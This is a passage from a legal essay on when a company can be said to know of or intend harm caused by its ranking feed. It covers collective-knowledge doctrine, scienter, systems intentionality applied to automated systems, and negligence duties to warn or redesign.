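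Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days. A bank that wilfully failed to report committed a felony if the failure was part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 within a year. The Bank of New England reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

The bank argued that several small cheques didn't make one large transaction. The court disagreed, because the regulation applied to the cash that changed hands, however many cheques were used. The other question was what the bank had known. The trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew whatever any of its employees knew from their work. She added that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B knew another and C a third, the bank knew all of it.

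The prosecution also had to prove that the bank acted wilfully, meaning with a specific intent to disobey the law. The judge told the jurors they could find this if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty. She told them to assess indifference by looking at what the bank had done to teach its staff the law, whether it checked that they followed it, and how it responded to the information it received.

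The jury convicted the bank on all 31 counts. On appeal, the bank argued that the instruction let a jury convict a company merely for having a poor communications network. The First Circuit replied that large companies divide their knowledge among departments, and that a company knows the sum of those parts. A company couldn't plead innocence just because no single employee had combined that knowledge.

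The evidence was much less scattered than in the example of A, B and C. Two head tellers knew about McDonough's withdrawals and the duty to report them. In May 1983, the bank had sent every branch manager and head teller a memo with instructions to count several transactions in a day together, and an auditor had discussed the point with both head tellers. Staff suspected that McDonough was a bookmaker. One teller testified that a head teller had deliberately not filed a report on him because he was "a good customer".

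Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, therefore read the conviction as depending on that head teller's intent, which would make collective knowledge unnecessary to the result. They are defence lawyers, and their reading favours companies, but the testimony supports it. But the jury acquitted both head tellers of helping the bank to break the law, and the First Circuit said that jurors could have found flagrant indifference in the staff's failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable. The jury may well have convicted the bank for its indifference as an organisation rather than for any one employee's intent.

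The bank's later conduct also counted against it. On 7 August 1984, investigators told the branch manager and a head teller that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had about a week to report his 31 July withdrawal, but it didn't. The judge allowed the jury to treat this failure as evidence of the bank's attitude during the earlier months. A company that does nothing after its research finds a harm may be creating similar evidence.

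The First Circuit took the doctrine from older trucking cases about federal rules on drivers' hours, logs and fitness to drive. In the best known of these, *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C.* (1974), a judge in Virginia found that a company's employees together knew it was breaking the rules, and that the company had declined to act.

According to Nyquist and colleagues, the trucking cases had three things in common: a regulation specified exactly what the company had to do, "wilful" could mean plain indifference to that regulation, and the facts suggested more than an honest mistake. A team that maintains a feed usually has no rule comparable to the 15-day reporting rule. A prosecutor would therefore have trouble applying these cases to a formula that nobody changed, at least until a legislature requires companies to act on what they find.

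### Carelessness doesn't add up to recklessness

The facts of *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc.*, which the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts decided in 2010, are closer to those of a case about a feed. Julia McCauley lived in a nursing home and had dementia. In 1999 a doctor ordered a bracelet for her that would sound an alarm and lock the front doors if she approached them. The nurses worked from treatment sheets that listed each resident's daily care. In January 2004 the director of nursing asked an administrative employee to clean up the sheets, but the employee misunderstood and deleted the bracelet orders.

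Two nurses were meant to check the sheets independently every month. They missed the deletion in February, only one nurse checked in March, and nobody checked in April. The substitute nurse on duty the night of 16 April didn't know McCauley, and he checked for a bracelet only if the sheet listed one. The next morning McCauley went out through the front doors in her wheelchair, without the bracelet, and died after falling down eight steps.

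Several employees knew that McCauley had tried to leave, just as a research team may know which videos hurt people. But the substitute nurse was following a sheet that no longer listed the constraint.

Massachusetts charged the company with involuntary manslaughter, which requires wanton or reckless conduct. Prosecutors wanted to combine the deletion, the failed checks and what the various nurses knew, but the court refused. It held that if each employee was at most careless, the company was at most careless too. It thought that convicting the company anyway might violate due process, because the company would carry the stigma of a serious crime that no person in it had the state of mind to commit.

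The ruling didn't end the prosecution, because another judge had already held that it could go ahead based on one nursing supervisor's conduct. Colleagues testified that they had discussed the deletions with her, though she denied having known of them when she checked the sheets. If the jury believed the colleagues, her knowledge alone might be enough to make the company guilty, even though the pooled knowledge of the other employees was not.

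The court did not object to combining employees' knowledge in itself. It noted that Massachusetts civil courts already treated a company as knowing something that no individual employee knew, but refused to construct a guilty state of mind in the same way. The state's Appeals Court soon made the same distinction in criminal law. Goodwin's *Massachusetts Court Upholds Collective Knowledge and Veil Piercing* (2011) describes a decision that accepted collective knowledge and distinguished the nursing home case. According to Nyquist and colleagues, prosecutors in the state can use the doctrine when the crime requires only knowledge, but not when it requires intent or recklessness. In 2022 the Appeals Court relied on what a company's employees collectively knew to find probable cause for a labour trafficking charge.

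Crudo and Schalkwyk justify the distinction by arguing that someone who knows both halves of a fact knows the fact, whereas innocent intentions don't combine into a guilty one. This seems right for a crime like fraud, but it is less clear for recklessness, which partly consists of knowing about a risk.

### False claims to the government

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The leading decision on collective knowledge under this law is *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

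SAIC, a company that advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling radioactive materials, certified that it had no conflicts of interest while also working for companies involved in a project to recycle such materials. A jury found that it had knowingly submitted 60 false claims, and the judgment came to about $6.5 million. The trial judge had told the jurors to combine everything the employees knew into "one collective pool of information". They could find that SAIC acted knowingly if that pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the falsehood.

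The D.C. Circuit threw out the False Claims Act verdict and ordered a new trial. It pointed out that the jury could have found SAIC liable under that instruction even if no single employee was aware, or recklessly unaware, of both the government contract and the conflicting work, and even if SAIC had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court regarded this as, in effect, liability for negligence, which Congress had written the statute to exclude.

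The court left the government two other ways to prove knowledge. If a company's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, the government may be able to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. The government may also win by showing that one employee knew about the conflicts and knew that they broke an important term of the contract, even if someone else sent the invoices. Another federal appeals court had reasoned in 2003 that if only the signer's knowledge counted, companies would set up separate offices that did nothing except sign certificates.

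### The pipeline prosecution

In September 2010 a gas pipeline owned by the utility PG&E ruptured and caught fire in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and injuring 58. Prosecutors charged the company, but no individuals, with knowingly and wilfully breaking pipeline safety rules. They told the grand jury that it could rely on the actions of all PG&E's employees and did not have to find any one of them guilty.

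PG&E asked the judge to dismiss the charges for that reason, and he refused in December 2015. Following the trucking cases, he reasoned that a company can be said to have wilfully disregarded a legal duty when its employees' knowledge shows that it failed to carry the duty out. In August 2016, the jury convicted PG&E on five safety counts and one count of obstructing the investigation (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020).

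Lawyers disagree about what the judge told that jury. Solow, in *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?*, wrote shortly after the verdict that jurors could infer PG&E's wilfulness from its legal duty. He called it the first trial in decades in which a company was convicted on a theory of collective intent. Nyquist and colleagues say the final instruction was stricter and let the jury find PG&E wilful only if a particular employee had been. They are probably right, because they cite the court's order on that instruction, while Solow's description resembles the pretrial ruling. If so, the conviction is weak support for collective intent, because prosecutors still needed a wilful employee, even though they never charged one.

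In 2016, a judge in the same district also refused to dismiss charges against FedEx because of similar instructions given to a grand jury. FedEx was accused of conspiring with online pharmacies to deliver illegal prescriptions, a very different charge from failing to follow a safety rule. The case ended before the judge had to decide how to instruct the trial jury.

### Statements to the public and to investors

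The executive's statement about the feed is most like those in fraud cases, where courts have been especially unwilling to pool employees' knowledge. In 2009, in the federal government's case against the tobacco companies, the D.C. Circuit said it doubted that a company intends to defraud people whenever its public statements contradict what its employees collectively know.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in 1964, in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. The newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors, some of which it could have caught by checking stories in its own files. Solow cites the Court's conclusion that those stories didn't prove the Times knew about the errors, because the plaintiff had to show that the people responsible for publishing the advertisement knew. *Sullivan* was a libel case that protected criticism of officials, so it doesn't govern research reports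 in a company's files. But a company's lawyers could make the same argument about a report that nobody outside the research team opened.

Investors who sue for securities fraud must set out facts in their complaint that strongly suggest scienter (intent or recklessness), before they can use discovery to get the company's documents. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004) that scienter depends on the state of mind of the officials who made, ordered or approved the challenged statement, or who supplied information or wording for it, and not on what others in the company knew.

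The Seventh Circuit was slightly more generous to plaintiffs in *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008). Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in 2006, when it had sold none. Investors could plead scienter without naming anyone, because the announcement would have needed approval from officials who knew enough about the company to know it was false. The court would be inferring that some unidentified person knew the whole truth, without combining what different people knew, so this isn't really collective knowledge.

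The executive's statement about diet videos probably isn't false enough for this. Somebody would have to compare a survey with a ranking formula to see that it is wrong, and it is easy to believe that nobody did. A company that had run 50 studies of teenagers and announced that it had never studied teenagers would be much closer to the General Motors example.

In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), the Second Circuit in New York applied these ideas to a safety claim. Investors sued over statements about how well a brand of surgical gown protected its wearers. They alleged that several employees knew the gowns had failed quality tests, but they lost because their complaint didn't connect those employees to the people who made the statements. The court accepted that a statement might be dramatic enough to show scienter by itself, but only in very rare cases.

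Some courts are less strict. In 2005 a federal judge in New York accepted that investors in WorldCom, a collapsed telecoms company, could rely on collective knowledge and intent in their case against its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Nyquist and colleagues report that the Sixth Circuit has recognised a version of collective scienter for complaints, and that the Third Circuit declined to decide the question in 2013. Where investors sue can therefore affect whether they see the internal documents that would name the right person.

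### The researcher, the engineer and the executive

The table below applies these rules to the diet videos. In the middle column, nobody has connected the survey with the formula or avoided doing so. In the last column, the executive had read the researcher's report before making the statement and knew that the feed ranked by viewing time. The table covers only the company's state of mind. A plaintiff would also have to prove the rest of the claim, including that the feed caused an injury.

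| Claim against the company | Nobody connected the facts | The executive knew both facts |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Can succeed | Can succeed, with stronger evidence |
| Failure to warn | Can succeed | Can succeed, with stronger evidence |
| Consumer deception, where intent isn't required | Can succeed | Can succeed, perhaps with a larger penalty |
| False Claims Act | Fails | Can succeed |
| Securities fraud | Fails in most courts | Can succeed |
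| Crime that requires only knowledge | Could succeed where courts pool knowledge | Can succeed |
| Crime that requires recklessness or intent | Generally fails | Can succeed |
| Punitive damages | Probably fail | Possible |

Most of the claims that succeed in the middle column do not rely on collective knowledge. A negligence plaintiff can argue that a careful company would have compared its survey with its formula, and that this company should have known what the comparison would show. The executive's ignorance is also not a defence to this kind of consumer deception claim.

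The False Claims Act row could apply, for example, if the company sold a version of the feed to a federal agency and certified that it was safe for teenagers. In the middle column, the government's claim fails if the company made reasonable efforts to check that the certification was true. If it had no process for passing research to the people who wrote its certificates, the government could argue that the company was reckless.

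The criminal rows are the least certain. A prosecutor would first need a crime that fits, and there may not be one. If a regulation required companies to act on such findings, the bank case suggests that a company flagrantly indifferent to it could be found to have wilfully broken it, even in the middle column. Punitive damages also usually require more than scattered knowledge. In California, for example, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed, authorised or approved the blameworthy conduct.

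Now suppose the executive still knows nothing, but the engineer has read the survey, hears the executive's statement, realises it is false, and says nothing. One employee now knows all the relevant facts, so ordinary imputation attributes that knowledge to the company. That could be enough under the False Claims Act, if the engineer also knew that the company was certifying the feed as safe and that this mattered to the government. It wouldn't be enough for securities fraud under *Southland*, unless the engineer had approved the statement or supplied something that went into it. A company can therefore know its statement is false and still not have scienter.

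### Should courts add knowledge up?

The best argument for collective knowledge is that, if only one person's complete knowledge counts, a company is safer when its researchers, engineers and executives don't talk to each other. The First Circuit was thinking of this kind of division when it called the jury instruction in the bank's case necessary. Someone who runs a small app alone, and does the survey, writes the formula and makes the public statement, knows that the statement is false. It seems unfair for a larger company to be better off because it split the same work among three people.

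But a company's employees can hold all the relevant facts between them without anyone connecting those facts. A company with 500 research reports and 200 terms in its ranking formula has 100,000 pairs to compare, while a court looks back at the one pair that caused the harm. If combining employees' knowledge were enough to prove fraud, nearly every false statement by a large company would be fraudulent, even when nobody had lied, because some employee would usually have known something that contradicted it.

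Solow argues that the doctrine isn't needed even when a company deliberately avoids learning the truth. A manager who keeps departments apart so that nobody finds out is wilfully blind, and prosecutors can impute that blindness to the company. The argument holds for deliberate separation, but large companies also separate research from engineering for ordinary reasons, like specialisation and office politics, and they get the same legal benefit without anyone having planned it. Even when somebody did plan it, proving that motive would be difficult.

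The judge in the bank case probably gave the most useful test when she told jurors to consider what the bank did to inform its staff and check on them. A company that routinely sends harm findings to its ranking team but misses one has made a mistake, while a company starts to look indifferent if it has no way of sending them and has heard before that this causes trouble. The D.C. Circuit takes a similar approach when it treats a company's structure as possible evidence of recklessness. Under both approaches, employees' pooled knowledge shows what the company could have worked out, but the plaintiff still needs evidence that the company was at fault for not working it out.

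For now, federal prosecutors seem less likely to rely on collective knowledge. Nyquist and colleagues report that in June 2025 the head of the Justice Department's criminal division told prosecutors of foreign bribery to concentrate on individual misconduct instead. That December, he and the deputy attorney general said prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they could also charge an individual. This policy doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs, who have brought most of the social media cases, and a later administration could drop it.

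### When the report reaches an executive

The dispute about pooling matters less in those cases because many of the findings reached senior executives. Zuckerberg, for example, received the 2018 survey on problematic use, and Béjar sent him the figures on bad experiences. If one senior person knows about the harm and knows that the system is still causing it, a plaintiff can rely on ordinary imputation without adding that person's knowledge to anyone else's.

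A plaintiff still has to show what that person knew, and when. A report that arrives a month after a public statement doesn't show that the statement was a lie, although it may make the statement hard to repeat honestly. An executive who reads that "teen well-being is a concern" learns far less than one who reads that a fifth of viewers felt worse and which ranking term was responsible. Sending a report doesn't prove that anyone read it, so lawyers look for replies, meeting notes and requests for more data. Béjar's unanswered message, for example, shows that Zuckerberg was sent the figures, but not what he thought of them.

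An executive may also read a finding and doubt it, as Zuckerberg doubted the case for hiding like counts. An executive with honest doubts still knows that researchers have reported a harm, which gives a careful company reason to investigate. That knowledge may not prove that the executive knew the harm was real.

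## Can the design of an automated system show what a company intended?

Imputation needs a person whose knowledge or intention can count as the company's. When a feed shows post A to a teenager, there may be no such person. The ranking program has no beliefs or wishes, and nobody at the company picked that post for that user. Writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, warned that if the law keeps equating a company's misconduct with its employees' misconduct, companies will become harder to hold liable as they automate.

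Judges and scholars have looked for the missing state of mind in the people who wrote the program, the design of the whole system, and the program itself, treated as part of the company.

### What the programmer knew

On 19 April 2017 a program owned by B2C2, a trading firm, sold about 309 units of the cryptocurrency Ether on an exchange run by Quoine. The price was about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal decided whether the sales were binding. A few days before the sales, Quoine had changed some passwords and forgotten to update its own pricing program, which normally placed most of the orders that kept the market going. With few orders left, the exchange's software treated two customers who had borrowed Ether as unable to repay it. It automatically bought Ether for them at the best price on offer, which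 was B2C2's price of about 10 bitcoin per unit.

Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had programmed that price as a fallback for times when the market was nearly empty. Quoine cancelled the trades, B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. But no human on either side had known about the trades when they happened. The court reasoned that a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, does only what its programmer set it to do. It therefore asked whether Boonen had written the program knowing that only a mistaken trader would ever accept that price, and meaning to profit from the mistake. The trial judge had found that he hadn't. Boonen mainly wanted to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had never thought about forced purchases. B2C2 won on the contracts. One judge,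 Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

The majority also said that knowledge counts up to the moment the contract is made, so the court will take into account whether the person running a program learned of a mistake after it was written and left it on to exploit that mistake. This rule matters more for harm findings than anything Boonen did. The engineers who wrote a feed's formula may have known nothing about bad experiences, but after the report arrives, a court using this approach could ask what the people running the feed knew and why they kept it running. *Quoine* is a contract case, however, so applying it to an injury claim would be an argument by analogy. The analogy is also imperfect because a manager who keeps post A for the extra minute is exploiting the post's appeal, and not obviously its harm.

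It is less clear how the test applies to systems that learn. The majority tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, and a Singapore article, *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, treats non-deterministic systems as a separate problem. A feed-ranking model doesn't fit either category very well. Once trained, it may always give the same score for the same inputs, yet nobody wrote a rule that sends diet videos to a particular girl.

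Two critics had raised a similar objection about B2C2's much simpler program. They thought it unrealistic to treat a programmer as having known about a future mistake. The court replied that the programmer only has to foresee the type of mistake. That reasoning works quite well for learning systems, if somebody has studied them. An engineer can't predict which post the model will show next, but may know from a survey what sort of post it tends to show, and to whom.

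### What the system is for

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, proposes a theory she calls systems intentionality in *Catching the corporate conscience* (2022). A company has no memory or mind of its own, so it needs systems, policies and practices to carry out its purposes while its staff come and go. Bant argues that because these systems exist to achieve something, a court can determine the company's intention from how they work, without inferring what any employee was thinking. She argues that this holds even if software has replaced all the people in a system.

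In *Rethinking Public Responsibility* (2024), Bant applies the theory to Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government introduced in 2016 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. When claims of harm surfaced, the government began to talk of administrative error. Bant concludes that the scheme's design shows a culpable state of mind well beyond the mistakes and ignorance that ministers and senior officials admitted to.

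The theory's main test in court was *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), decided by the High Court of Australia. Captain Cook College sold online diplomas for up to A$20,000. The government paid the fees, and students who were still enrolled two weeks into a unit owed the government that unit's fee plus 20%. The college found most of its students through agents, who earned commission only when a student stayed enrolled past that point. It knew that some agents misled people or signed up people who couldn't do the course.

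The college had two safeguards. An employee phoned applicants about 48 hours after they applied, when the agent would no longer be with them, to check that they understood the debt. Staff also withdrew students who never logged in and couldn't be reached. The college also had something like a harm finding. A partner's online campus didn't withdraw such students, and a 2014 investigation found that about 85% of those who passed the deadline there had never logged in.

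In 2015, agents complained that the college's enrolment process was too difficult and took their recruits elsewhere. A manager urged the college to keep its checks. On 7 September, the college stopped withdrawing students it could not reach and replaced its phone call to students with one that the agent started and could listen to.

| | November 2014 to 6 September 2015 | 7 September to 18 December 2015 |
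|---|---|---|
| Course enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Enrolments that passed the first deadline | 806 | 6,032 |
| Share of those with no login | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Fees claimed and not returned | A$7.4 million | A$54.2 million |

About A$46.1 million of the second sum, or 85%, was for enrolments with no login at all.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued under a statute that bans unconscionable business conduct, including a "system of conduct", even if no particular victim is identified. The college argued that it had never intended its agents to misbehave, but it lost at every stage.

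The High Court judges reached that conclusion for different reasons. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot didn't need Bant's theory. They held that conduct can be unconscionable because it foreseeably makes misconduct more likely to go undetected, even if nobody intends the misconduct, and that the harm in this case was already known and commonplace. Justice Gordon adopted the theory. She inferred from the dismantled safeguards that the college intended the result, and she listed the default settings of automated programs among the things that can prove a system of conduct. Justice Edelman similarly wrote that automated processes can supply a company's acts and intentions if senior people authorised the system they belong to.

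Bant counts Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as agreeing with Gordon on this point, which gives the theory the support of four of the seven judges. She thinks their reasoning arguably applies beyond this statute. But a later court could easily confine the decision to laws that mention systems, as this one does, and the case wasn't about an algorithm.

### From foreseen to intended

According to Edelman, people intend a result if they choose it as an end or as a means to an end. Even if they foresee a result as inevitable, that is only evidence that they chose it. A fugitive who boards a plane from London to Manchester to escape intends to go to Manchester, however much he dislikes the place. In the same way, the college may not have wanted unsuitable students for their own sake, but its revised system made money by enrolling them.

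One way to apply this to a feed is to ask whether the company would still benefit if the harm didn't happen. The college would have lost 85% of the fees from those months without the students who never logged in. The feed company, however, would earn just as much if post A held people's attention for four minutes and upset nobody. On Edelman's definition, the bad experience looks like a side effect, so the company doesn't intend it by leaving the penalty at zero, even if it has read the survey.

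Some harms are closer to being a means to the system's objective. If a teenager keeps scrolling at 1 a.m. because she can't stop, the objective rewards the same minutes that hurt her. If the court accepts Edelman's definition, a plaintiff should therefore find it easier to argue intention with evidence of compulsive use than with evidence about body image.

Gordon inferred intent more readily, moving quite directly from a foreseen and inevitable consequence to an intended one. Taken alone, that step would also imply that a carmaker intends crashes because it knows some of its customers will crash. The step is easier to defend in the college's case, because the college removed protections it knew were working.

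### Is leaving the formula alone a choice?

A company that runs a feed may never have had such protections. Its lawyers can argue that doing nothing after receiving a report is different from removing a safeguard. Bant's chapter *Corporate Evil* (2024) offers the answer that gaps and omissions built into a system may themselves be choices.

Leaving a known harm out of a feed's ranking formula can plausibly be called a choice. Engineers keep testing and launching new versions of the formula, so a company that "left it alone" has probably readopted it many times since the research report, each time without a term that penalizes the harm. But the formula also lacks thousands of other terms that nobody has considered, and it would be odd to call all of those omissions choices. An omission looks like a choice once someone with the power to add the term has seen both the finding and a workable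 fix. Instagram's unapproved classifier for posts that make teenagers feel bad about their looks is a fairly good example. If the report never left the research team, the design shows that the company was pursuing viewing time, and perhaps that it didn't care what else happened, but not that it decided to accept the harm.

Bant would probably be less forgiving. In an article for ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, she argues that a company needs audits and ways to correct its systems when they go wrong. On this view, a company that pays for research but has no way to get the findings to its ranking team has a system for ignoring research. It also matters whether anyone had already noticed this gap.

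Hindsight makes intent harder to judge, because once a harm is known, the design that caused it can look deliberate. The Australian statute bars courts from considering circumstances that weren't reasonably foreseeable at the time. The trial judge in the college case also said the case would have been quite different if the college had been trying to protect students and had misjudged how to do it. A dated finding of harm can therefore help a company defend what it did before that date, but it helps the plaintiff challenge what the company did afterwards. The college stopped enrolling students in December 2015 but kept claiming fees for students already enrolled until September 2016, and the courts treated those continued claims as part of its unconscionable conduct.

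### Ranking hotels, and corporate culture

A regulator can sometimes use a system's design as evidence without proving any state of mind. Trivago, a hotel comparison site, advertised that it would help people find the best price. In *ACCC v Trivago* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia heard expert evidence on the site's ranking algorithm and found that it gave a lot of weight to how much booking sites paid Trivago for each click. In about two thirds of listings, Trivago highlighted an offer that was more expensive than another available offer. The court found that Trivago had misled consumers, and in 2022 ordered it to pay A$44.7 million. The ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, could make its case by comparing the algorithm's design with the advertising. If a social media company claimed that its feed puts well-being first, a regulator could similarly use a ranking formula with no term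 for well-being against it.

Australia's federal Criminal Code goes further and lets prosecutors prove a company's fault through its culture. They can show that the culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance with the law. "Culture" includes policies and practices, so a ranking objective that a company keeps despite repeated warnings might count. But prosecutors have rarely used the provision, and they would still need an offence that covers the company's conduct.

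### The algorithm as part of the company's mind

Diamantis's *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) applies the philosophical theory of the extended mind to companies and their algorithms. On this theory, a person's mind can include the things they think with, such as a notebook they rely on to remember. Diamantis says the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" what is on their servers and "intend" what their automated systems decide (quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter, *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*).

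This would solve the problem of the researcher and the engineer who never speak, because the company would know both the survey and the formula, which are on its servers, and would intend to show post A because its ranking system selected it. But intending to show a post isn't the same as intending to upset the person who sees it, so Edelman's distinction still applies. The objection to pooling employees' knowledge is also stronger here, because if storing information were enough, a large platform would "know" of almost every harm that left a trace in its logs.

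Diamantis has also argued for what he calls functional corporate knowledge, which depends on the part information plays in a company's operations and not on which employee has it. That limit is sensible, but it might excuse a company whose survey found a harm and never influenced its ranking system, because the survey played hardly any part in the system's decisions. To cover that company, the test would have to include information a company could easily have used, and it would then start to resemble constructive knowledge.

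Other scholars have tried to avoid punishing companies just for being complicated. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* proposes letting criminal juries combine employees' knowledge only where a company's internal controls had become too weak. Diamantis (2020), in *The Body Corporate*, describes William Laufer's proposal to compare the defendant with average companies acting in similar ways. That comparison is fair to large companies, but if every feed ranks by viewing time alone, none of them looks unusual. The trial judge in the college case said that a practice can be unconscionable even if everyone else is exploiting the same badly designed scheme.

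### Britain still looks for a person

English criminal law traditionally treated a company as having a guilty state of mind only if its "directing mind and will", usually the board and a few top officers, had one. Bant quotes the legal scholar James Gobert's complaint that this rule works best in small companies whose directors know everything, which is where it is least needed.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened the group of people whose crimes count as the company's. A company now commits fraud or another economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running, or making decisions about, a substantial part of the business. The head of ranking at a social media company could well qualify. In 2025 the government proposed extending the rule to all crimes.

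But the manager must still have committed the offence, with whatever state of mind it requires. If only the researchers saw the report, she probably hasn't, and the design of the feed can't substitute for the intention she lacked. The design would mainly be useful as evidence against her if she approved the formula and now says she didn't know what it rewarded.

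## When must a company that knows of a danger warn or redesign?

People who sue over an injury usually don't have to prove that the company intended anything. In a negligence claim for failure to warn, the plaintiff has to show what a careful company would have known and what it would have told her. California judges read juries a standard instruction on this claim, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025). Under it, the plaintiff must prove that:

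1. the defendant made, distributed or sold the product;
2. it knew or reasonably should have known that the product was dangerous, or likely to be, in foreseeable use;
3. it knew or reasonably should have known that users wouldn't realise the danger;
4. it didn't warn adequately;
5. a reasonable company in its position would have warned;
6. she suffered harm, and the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in it.

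Collective knowledge matters much less under a "should have known" standard than in fraud or criminal cases, because jurors can decide that a careful company would have connected its survey with its ranking formula.

### What a maker should know

Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation from the late 1930s to 1968, and learned in 1969 that he had asbestosis, a disease caused by breathing asbestos dust. He sued eleven manufacturers and died before the trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. But one of their expert witnesses testified that doctors knew in the 1930s that the dust caused the disease. None of the manufacturers had tested how their products affected the people who installed them.

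The Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict for Borel's widow. It held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its own product, which includes keeping up with published science. The manufacturer must also do its own testing, in proportion to the danger, rather than wait for others to warn of it. If courts apply this rule to a social media company, the company can't excuse itself by showing that nobody read the research report or that it never commissioned one.

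But a company can't warn of a danger that nobody could have discovered. Carl Anderson, an electrician who had worked near asbestos in a naval shipyard, sued the asbestos makers in strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm from a defective product no matter how careful it was. The makers wanted to argue that science hadn't yet revealed the danger. Justice Panelli (1991) held for the California Supreme Court in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* that they could, because a maker has to warn only of risks that were known, or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available, when it sold the product.

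Panelli also explained how failure-to-warn claims differ in negligence and strict liability. Suppose a maker's own tests find no danger, but other scientists have found one. A jury might find that the maker reasonably trusted its own tests and so wasn't negligent. Under strict liability, the maker's reasons don't matter, and it has to warn of dangers the scientific community knew about. Justice Mosk, who disagreed with part of the decision, thought this made little practical difference, since the plaintiff has to prove actual or constructive knowledge either way.

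A social media company's own research may find a harm that outside scientists still dispute. California's jury instruction on strict liability, *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), refers to risks that were known, or knowable from generally accepted science. A company could point to the small average effects in published experiments and argue that generally accepted science had not established the risk. This argument is weaker in negligence, where the company's own research is part of what it knew. An internal finding of harm is therefore probably more useful to a plaintiff in negligence than in strict liability, at least while the published science is unsettled.

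### Products that change every week

These rules mostly depend on what the maker knew when it sold the product. But if a company learns of a danger years later, many courts require it to warn people who already have the product. The best-known version of this duty is in the Third Restatement of Torts on products liability (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow. A seller must warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would, which depends on four conditions: the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk; it can identify the users, who are probably unaware of the risk; it can reach them with a warning they can act on; and the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

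A ladder manufacturer may fail the second and third conditions because it doesn't know who owns its ladders, but a company that runs a feed knows every account and can show all its users a warning the same day.

The Restatement puts tighter limits on when sellers must fix old products. It generally makes a seller liable over a recall only if the government ordered the recall and the seller didn't comply, or if the seller started one voluntarily and did it carelessly. California law goes further. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* cites a 1984 case in which the maker of a front-end loader learned of injuries after the machine was on the market. The court held that a jury could find a duty to warn, a duty to run an adequate retrofit campaign, or both. Retrofitting loaders means finding them and sending out parts and mechanics, but a company can change a ranking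 formula on its own servers.

A plaintiff might not need the post-sale duty if the company releases a new version of its feed every week. She can argue that each version is a new product, and that the company had to design and label it using what it knew that week. Someone who joined in 2017 and became ill in 2022 could then rely on a survey from 2019.

### When a warning isn't enough

Under the Second Restatement, from 1965, a product that was safe if people followed its warning was not defective. The Third Restatement rejects this. A company that can reasonably design a danger out of a product should do so, and a warning doesn't excuse leaving a significant part of the danger in place. People miss warnings, forget them and get careless, so a guard on a saw prevents more injuries than a warning label. For the same reason, a company that could reasonably have set its penalty weight at 10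 couldn't excuse showing post A by telling users that some posts might upset them.

What is reasonable depends on the cost. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* tells jurors to balance the likelihood and severity of harm, as the company knew or should have known them, against the burden of reducing it. Suppose that a minute of viewing earns the company one cent. Showing post B instead of post A costs it that cent and lowers the chance of a bad experience by 18 percentage points. The change is worth making if

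0.18 × average harm per bad experience > 1 cent

which means that the average bad experience has to do more than about 5.6 cents of harm. That sounds like an easy case for the plaintiff. But the company would reply that most bad experiences are passing moments for which the law pays nothing. If only one in a million contributed to an illness costing $50,000, the average harm would be 5 cents, and the company would narrowly win the argument. The balance therefore depends heavily on how often a bad experience leads to something worse, which a survey about the past week can't measure.

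### The Pinto

The classic case of a known danger left in a design is the Ford Pinto. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto's petrol tank burst, and the fire killed the driver, Lilly Gray, and badly burned her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw.

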